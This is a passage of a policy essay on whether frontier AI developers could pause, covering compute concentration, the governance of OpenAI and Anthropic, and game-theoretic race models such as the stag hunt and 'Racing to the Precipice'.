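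Three older Claude models, like GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, show that capability can rise without a better pretrained base. Kaplan found that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss (the error that log-perplexity measures). Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error, can raise capability a great deal without changing that loss. It also uses compute, so at least some of the improvement required more of it.

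Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about prices and efficiency, renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations costs between about $120 million and $560 million. Such a run would strain MiniMax, which spent $141 million on all its research compute in a year, or Z.ai, which spent $216 million. A large technology company or a government could easily afford it. Compute is therefore a weaker barrier than it would be if every frontier model needed the world's largest data centre for months.

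Other companies may not be able to do as well with so little compute. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He also acknowledged that publishing the compute figure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. Rivals now know that a frontier model can be trained with that much compute, even if they don't know how to do it.

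### What remains concentrated

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The estimate leaves out chips smuggled into China, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so it probably understates the Chinese share.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who does frontier research, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips and Google rents out many of its own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

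| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These totals include the compute used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's total. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. All five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and a rich newcomer could in principle rent some of the rest.

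The newcomer would have to spend heavily to keep up. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years, and the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch's Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

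#### Chips and data centres

The supply of chips limits Chinese developers more than the cost of any one training run does. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough that they don't sit idle. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker. That gap should narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times.

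Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise concludes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. Chinese companies also use foreign chips, which is one reason the compute gap for their developers is smaller, at about 16 times. How many foreign chips they can get depends partly on American export controls.

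The largest data centres are American too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene at 824. Epoch works partly from satellite images of cooling equipment, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three could easily be wrong.

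Comparing sites by electrical power also misses differences between their chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts that site's computing power at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and its cost at $35.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives figures of 81,000 H100s and $6.4 billion for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's site therefore has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, at about two and a half times the cost per unit.

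### Compute matters most for going first

Even if frontier models need so few operations, the amount of hardware matters, partly because it affects how long training takes. By a rough calculation with Denain and Wu's formula, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of Colossus 2 for about four days and all of Horinger for about two months. This assumes that the chips run at a quarter of their peak speed.

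A company that knows its method will work can tolerate a two-month wait, but one that doesn't know has to try many methods. In the same two months, Colossus 2 could complete about fourteen runs of that size, or well over a thousand at a hundredth of the size. Kaplan makes a similar distinction, calling compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research but reporting that individual Claude models needed less of it than outsiders assumed. ChinaTalk argues that companies with more compute can run more experiments and probably also have the best researchers, and it therefore rejects the idea that scarcity makes Chinese developers better at finding new algorithms.

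This helps to explain why followers have stayed within months of the leaders without overtaking them. It also makes the sceptics' claim much stronger for one company than for all the leaders together. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was very short in November. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each have ample compute and their own research to continue with, so the frontier could keep moving without anyone distilling Claude or stealing its weights.

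If every leading American developer stopped at once, Chinese companies would probably need seven to nine months to reach today's frontier, with existing American models still available to copy. They would then have nobody to follow, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would reach new capabilities 13 or 14 months later than the Americans would have. That estimate assumes that Chinese developers would have no more chips than they do now.

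A company that stops alone might even free up compute for its rivals. Heavy demand from OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped raise the price of renting AI chips by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch, so there is little spare capacity. If either company gave up its leases, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX could rent the same chips to a competitor. To prevent that, the company would have to keep paying for the chips and use them for something else, such as safety research.

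## Whether a board can hold out against investors and staff

A company that stopped training but kept its chips would still need money from investors and customers to pay for them. Its staff would watch rivals catch up while their shares lost value. Sceptics assume that these people would override or replace the board before a pause had much effect. At Anthropic and OpenAI, outside investors have little formal power to do that. But OpenAI's staff and main supplier had no formal power over its board in November 2023, and within five days they got it to reverse its most important decision.

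### What the two companies owe

Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 and Anthropic at about $350 billion a month later, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic passed OpenAI in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November, and the company was worth about $1.3 trillion at that day's close. OpenAI was seeking new investment at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

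| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Value in late 2025 | $500 billion | about $350 billion |
| Value in November 2026 | $1.25 trillion (sought) | about $1.3 trillion (first close) |
| Revenue, as a yearly rate | $50 billion | about $67 billion |
| Compute commitments | about $1.4 trillion | about $895 billion |

The bottom two rows are only roughly comparable. OpenAI gave investors its revenue figure in October, while Anthropic's is four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. The $1.4 trillion for OpenAI's commitments is Altman's estimate from November 2025, which covers eight years, and not all of it was binding. Even so, Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the current rate, and OpenAI's about 28. Both companies have made commitments that assume they will sell far more AI than they do now.

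### How money puts pressure on a board

OpenAI depends more than Anthropic on its next funding round, so it has more to fear from investors who dislike a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The November share sales raised another $107 billion, although some of that went to existing shareholders who were selling. Even if all of it had gone to Anthropic, the company's cash would cover just over a quarter of its compute commitments. Anthropic could afford a long pause, but it would have to keep growing to meet those commitments.

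Customers would keep paying for existing models during a pause in research, so the fixed compute contracts would become a financial problem mainly once rivals had better models to sell. With OpenAI and Anthropic as close as they were in November, that might take only weeks.

An AI company's cloud supplier can also be its investor and competitor. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to Microsoft's servers, according to a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. A year later, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its public offering, according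 to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

These partners have few votes because most of them hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A threat to withhold computing power has little force against a company that has decided to train less. Losing that power could still damage sales, because Anthropic and OpenAI also serve their customers from rented machines. Anthropic buys from several suppliers, so no single one has as much leverage over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023.

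A stock-market listing gives a company a share price that everyone can watch. Legal experts told NPR that commercial demands might cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders, so a falling price would affect the board indirectly, by making it costlier to raise money and by reducing the value of the staff's shares. But a postponed model is unlikely to make index-tracking funds sell, and the analytics firm Intropic expects these funds to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026.

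Staff are the hardest to replace. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, NPR reports. That averages about $44 million each, though most will have much less. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of this wealth depends on the future share price. Engineers who think a pause will make them poorer can leave for a company that isn't pausing.

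So far, short pauses have not led investors or staff to revolt. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and in October it was still seeking money at a higher valuation than before.

### Five days in November 2023

On paper, few boards have had more freedom to defy investors than the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI in November 2023. It had six members, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote, and the directors had no duty to make money for them. In general, only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains.

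On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Over the weekend Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, and several venture capital firms pressed the board to take Altman back. Talks failed on Sunday night, and the directors appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there.

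On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had a job for every OpenAI employee. By that evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. The old board gave way because it was about to lose nearly all its employees, not because a court had overruled it or investors had outvoted it.

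The staff had a lot of money at stake. They had been expecting to sell shares to outside investors, and during the crisis some of those investors were pulling out and considering valuing the shares at zero. The sale went through in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. But loyalty to Altman and pressure from colleagues may have mattered too, and we can't tell from a list of signatures how much each counted.

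### Poor preparation or the power of capital

The board's handling of the dismissal helped its opponents. It gave no example of Altman's lack of candour, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, did not give a detailed public account of the board's reasons until May 2024. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did, and the directors had no permanent successor ready. In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023), board advisers said the company needed a succession plan and a better strategy for communicating with outsiders.

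The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board and found in March 2024 that the old board had acted in a hurry, without making a full inquiry or warning important partners. A board with a respected successor ready and a reason it could explain might have kept most of its staff.

WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's staff therefore never had to decide whether to revolt against a pause the board had justified on safety grounds. People who join AI companies partly because they worry about AI might react very differently to such a pause.

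Better preparation would not have removed Microsoft's job offers, however, or made the shares worth less to the people who held them. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told management that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. If they had meant it and held out, most of the staff would have gone to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and continued the same research there, outside the directors' control.

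The crisis is good evidence that staff and a rich partner can beat an unprepared board, but much weaker evidence that they would always beat a prepared one. But to slow AI, and not just keep its seats, a board needs its researchers to stay and accept the decision.

### What public benefit law permits

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

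If directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will uphold almost any balance that a person of sound judgement could approve. They could defend either stopping training for six months or racing ahead. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that the law gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". He knew of no way for the public to sue if directors neglected the public purpose.

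Shareholders can sue over how the board strikes this balance. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first-day closing price, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, so many investors could bring a case, though few would be likely to win. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also warned buyers in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon business for the sake of its purpose, which would make it hard for them to argue that a pause had surprised them.

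A public benefit charter probably makes the most difference when somebody offers a very high price for the company. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by turning down such a high offer, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent that situation. It adds less when a board wants only a short pause, because an ordinary company's directors already have wide discretion over everyday decisions, including whether to postpone a product.

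### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation kept control of the company's board despite its minority stake.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not challenging OpenAI's plan. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, whereas ordinary public benefit law tells directors to weigh the two against each other. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

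Another condition concerns the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a model and can halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board only as an observer. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for releases to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential.

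The committee's clearest power is over releases, not training. If the Foundation wanted to stop training and the company's directors refused, the Foundation would have to replace them. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting to replace themselves.

### Anthropic's trust and the people who can change it

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can stop a training run or a release only through the directors they choose.

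The trust was slow to use even its power to appoint directors. TIME reported in 2024 that the trust was due to fill three of the board's five seats by that November, but its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

The trust's hold on the board majority is also weaker than it appears. The trust elects three of the seven directors outright, and the founders' votes decide another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. If the trust wanted a pause and the founders didn't, it could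 count on only three of the seven votes.

Directors elected by the trust also owe duties to shareholders. In November 2023, Anthropic's clients and investors asked Israel whether the company might have a crisis like OpenAI's, and he said it couldn't happen there. TIME gives the directors' duties to shareholders as one reason for his confidence, but the same duties that reassured investors also make the trust less able to slow the company down.

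The trust's legal designers arranged for the shareholder majority needed to change its terms to grow as the technology became more powerful, they explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). At first, shareholders could change the terms with 75% of the votes, or by another route that involved the founders and preferred shareholders. The threshold rose to 85% in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Non-voting shares, such as Amazon's and Google's, didn't count.

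The structure gives a careful board good protection against outside investors but much less against the company's founders and employees. NPR reports that since the listing, dissolving the trust has required the consent of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders, so any one founder can stop outside investors from dissolving it. But Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees if, for example, they disagreed with them about holding back a model for two months of extra tests.

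Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, but he considers it a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

| Body | What it can lawfully stop | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's company board | Any training or release | OpenAI paused some training twice in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Releases, through its committee; anything else by replacing the company's directors | No public case |
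| Safety and Security Committee | Releases | Its chair won't say |
| Anthropic's board | Any training or release | Anthropic delayed one large training run for security |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing directly; it can replace three directors alone | No public case of a removal |

The three stops in the table were company decisions, and none shows that a trust or foundation forced reluctant managers to stop. That has apparently never happened at a frontier developer. The closest case is Altman's dismissal, which lasted less than a week.

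### Pressure from people who are not shareholders

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company that would make more money by polluting. Each small shareholder dislikes pollution but knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so each sells. Managers expect this, so they pollute first to keep the share price high enough to deter bidders.

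*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power but failed to guard against staff and cloud suppliers, whom they paid partly in shares. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder and can also cripple the company by leaving. On this account, OpenAI's board was protected from shareholders but still lost to the company's employees and Microsoft.

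One remedy would be to link staff shares to safety, so that employees receive fewer of them after an accident. But somebody would have to measure safety, and some harms may appear only years after the shares have been paid out. Companies could also borrow on terms that penalize them for abandoning their mission, such as debt that would then convert into shares and dilute the other shareholders. However, startups might not find enough lenders willing to accept a low return for the sake of the mission.

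The chapter acknowledges that its account of OpenAI's crisis is partly speculation. A better objection is that staff don't always want to go faster. Some Anthropic employees have called for the company to slow its training of new models, according to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit in September 2026, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so a pause would cost them less personally.

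Staff who can stop a board from pausing can also keep it from racing, if enough of them want to. But their shares give them a reason to prefer speed, and those who feel most strongly about safety may resign first. Coxon's protest had less leverage than a letter from 700 people who had another job waiting.

### Whether mission guardians can do more than damage

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that boards with the power to put a mission ahead of profit can hurt investors badly and still fail to help the mission. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want a profit, then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of that profit to give up. Most critics of these structures have the opposite fear, that boards will give in to financial pressure.

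A paper described in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) uses the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a precedent. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories. Several American state pension funds then sold their Unilever investments, and the dispute contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value, according to the article's account of the paper. Unilever later transferred the rights to sell the ice cream there, so sales continued.

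Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's governance failed in two ways in 2023. The board put investors' money at risk by firing Altman, yet he came back and several prominent safety researchers later left. They think Anthropic's investors were safer because a large enough majority of them could remove the guardians, but that this power, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", also made the guardians weaker. Under the new rules, using it requires every founder's agreement. Fried told DT Next that the changes before the listing "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed.

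Two failures are a small sample, and both boards might have done better with more power. Ben & Jerry's board failed to stop the sales because Unilever could bypass it, and OpenAI's board failed because its staff could bypass it. Investor losses aren't decisive either, because a board that exists to put safety ahead of profit will sometimes have to cost investors money. Since OpenAI's directors weren't acting on safety concerns, their failure is also weak evidence about guardians who are.

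Still, the comparison supports the sceptics on pace. In both cases the board could cause a crisis but couldn't stop the activity it objected to, because someone else could continue it.

### Who would enforce a company's promises

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, concluded in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies can't govern themselves. They thought some companies had good intentions but expected self-regulation to be "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives" (quoted in TIME). They wanted governments to take an active part. Financial Express (2026) made a similar argument after the September calls to slow down, saying that companies can't compete, set the rules and enforce them at the same time.

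Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that WilmerHale's review had not found that safety concerns required replacing Altman, and they pointed to the new safety committee. Their reply rebuts Toner and McCauley's use of the 2023 crisis more than their general argument. Company insiders can weaken a committee they set up unless someone outside has the right to object.

California and Delaware can now hold OpenAI to the conditions of its reorganisation, whereas at Anthropic, according to the trust's legal designers, the company itself and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but have little reason to sue trustees who allow a profitable risk.

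Anthropic's founders have kept more control inside the company, while OpenAI's conditions give outsiders more say. Neither arrangement requires a board to pause. If a board chose to pause, OpenAI's directors could tell investors that they were legally forbidden to put profit first on a safety question, while Anthropic's could say only that they were not legally required to do so.

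## Why rivals' choices limit a careful company

Even a board with loyal staff, patient investors and a clear legal right to pause has to guess what its rivals will do. Sceptics predict that rivals won't wait. Martin's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma would explain why, since in that situation each company does better by racing, whatever the others do. But the comparison holds only if the companies aren't too worried about the danger. If they are worried enough, each would rather stop than race, provided it trusts the others to stop too.

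### Two companies and two games

Suppose two companies are level, and each has to choose whether to stop or continue. The payoffs in this example are invented. If both stop, each gets 6. If only one continues, it takes most of the market and gets 10, and the other gets 1. If both continue, each gets 5. Continuing also risks a disaster that would leave both companies with nothing, and this risk is the same whether one company continues or both do.

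If both companies put the risk at 10%, every payoff shrinks by a tenth unless both stop. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Risk of disaster 10% | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | 0.9, 9 |
| A continues | 9, 0.9 | 4.5, 4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B stops, A gets 9 by continuing and only 6 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 4.5 by continuing and only 0.9 by stopping. A therefore continues in either case, and so does B. Each gets 4.5, although each would have gotten 6 if both had stopped.

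Now suppose both companies put the risk at 50%.

| Risk of disaster 50% | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | 0.5, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them could leave to catch a hare. A now prefers to stop if B stops, because its payoff is 6 rather than 5, but it still prefers to continue if B continues. Neither company therefore has a reason to change course alone, whether both have stopped or both are racing.

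The game changes at a risk of 40%, where continuing alone is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6, the same as stopping together. The two tables have the same commercial rewards and differ only in the companies' beliefs about danger.

Even in the stag hunt, a company needs to trust its rival to stop. At a risk of 50%, A should stop only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to stop. At a risk of 80%, a chance of one in six is enough, because A has much less to gain by racing.

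The companies may also disagree about the danger. If A puts the risk at 50% and B puts it at 10%, B will continue whatever A does. A can predict this, so it continues too, although it would have stopped alongside a company that also put the risk at 50%.

In these tables, a company that stops alone loses out without making anyone safer. Two racing companies might be more dangerous than one if they push each other to hurry, but the effect would have to be very large to change A's choice. If one racer meant a 50% risk, a second would have to raise it above 90% before A preferred to stop while B continued.

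We can't tell from the September 2026 calls to slow down which game the companies think they are playing, because in both games each company prefers a joint stop to a joint race. The games differ in what a company would do after its rival had actually stopped, and no frontier developer has yet had to make that choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he also called a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So he cares about who wins as well as whether there is a disaster, and the tables above leave out who wins.

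### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team decides how careful to be, not whether to stop.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 therefore has a 60% chance of causing one.

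A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. That is also the follower's chance of success if it wins, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. If the follower holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower gets 1 − e when it does. Holding back is therefore worth s(1 − e). The follower holds back if

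s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. The follower would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2 to overtake it. Winning that way would be worth 0.2 to the follower, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower has nothing to gain by overtaking.

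If the leader chose a more careful safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for holding back, so it would overtake. The leader would lose the race, and the world would still face a 60% chance of disaster despite the leader's extra caution.

Lower enmity makes the leader much safer. With the same lead, its safety is complete if e falls to 0.2, but drops to 0.2 if e rises to 1.

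The lead D is measured against the speed a team would gain by abandoning every precaution. If complete safety delayed a company by six months, D would be about 0.04 for a lead of one week, which is roughly what Anthropic had over OpenAI in November on the public evidence. With enmity of 0.5, the model predicts a safety level of about 0.08, close to no precautions at all. Anthropic was visibly more careful than that. That month, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The model captures a pressure on companies but overstates how much they give in to it.

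### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less about each other. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is small, a team can make up for low capability by cutting corners. When µ is large, capability matters much more.

If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same safety level, s. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the teams choose that level, capped at 1.

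If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions than stronger ones.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
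| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each team is less likely to win without cutting corners and the gap between the best two tends to be smaller. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams cut corners then, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

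Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge. They also suggested lowering enmity between them by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between AI teams, and its most surprising finding is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. In the model, the danger is never higher when teams know neither, and it is usually much lower. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and two teams that learn they are close have a reason to cut safety precautions to get ahead of each other.

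That finding is a problem for proposals to publicly measure the capabilities of leading AI systems. If OpenAI and its rivals publish comparable scores, as Pachocki has suggested, a shared speed limit would be easier to check, but the companies may also learn that their capabilities are nearly equal. However, the finding concerns information about capability, whereas in a stag hunt each company mainly needs to know whether the other will stop. Secrecy makes that harder to find out, and Armstrong and colleagues recognised that keeping capabilities secret could make it harder to build trust.

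### What the result depends on

In the model, the first team to finish wins everything. In practice, the leading AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, and a company that falls behind can lead again later, so they have less reason to gamble than the teams in the model. But the model fits better if a company expects recursive self-improvement to turn a small lead into a permanent one.

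Another assumption in the model is that precautions always slow a company down. Some do, such as a delay for more testing, but others help sell the product because customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files.

A third assumption is that all the teams agree about the danger. If they disagree, the careful company's position can get worse. Suppose the follower in the earlier example wrongly believes that disaster is impossible. It will drop all its precautions if it has any preference for winning. To stay ahead, the leader then has to cut its own safety from 0.4 to 0.2, the size of its lead, D. The leader knows this creates an 80% risk of disaster, but it still prefers that to losing, because a follower with no precautions would be certain to cause a disaster if it won.

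*To Regulate or Not*, published in 2020 by The Anh Han and three colleagues, later changed other parts of the model. Teams race over many rounds and choose each time between a safe, slow method and an unsafe, fast one. An unsafe team can lose its own gains in an accident. When that risk is high enough, teams choose safety without outside pressure. When it is very low, everyone does better by going fast. At risks between these extremes, and only there, teams choose the unsafe method even though they would all be better off if everyone chose the safe one.

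Han and colleagues also found that teams that ignore safety tend to win if the prize can be reached soon. If the prize is far away, what teams earn along the way matters more, and under some conditions society would benefit if they took more risks. Competition therefore doesn't always lead companies to neglect safety, though people who think powerful AI is both near and dangerous have the most reason to expect that it will.

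*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, names five conditions that could help AI companies cooperate: the companies trust each other, both gain from cooperation, both lose if it fails, neither loses much if the other cheats, and neither gains much by cheating. The tables above show how the fourth condition works. When the risk is 50%, a company that would keep a market worth 1 if it stopped alone needs a two-in-three chance that its rival will stop too. If it would keep a market worth 3, it needs only an even chance. A company with a lot of cash and loyal customers can therefore take a bigger chance on a rival's promise to stop.

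### What OpenAI promised about its rivals

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, warned that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence could become a race without time for precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to succeeding first. The Charter said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

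In Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI is promising to have no enmity towards a careful rival. If the leader believed this promise, it would have no reason to cut corners, and the two teams would in effect merge. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, so it can keep racing without breaking the promise if it doubts its rivals' values. In November 2026 OpenAI was still competing with all its rivals.

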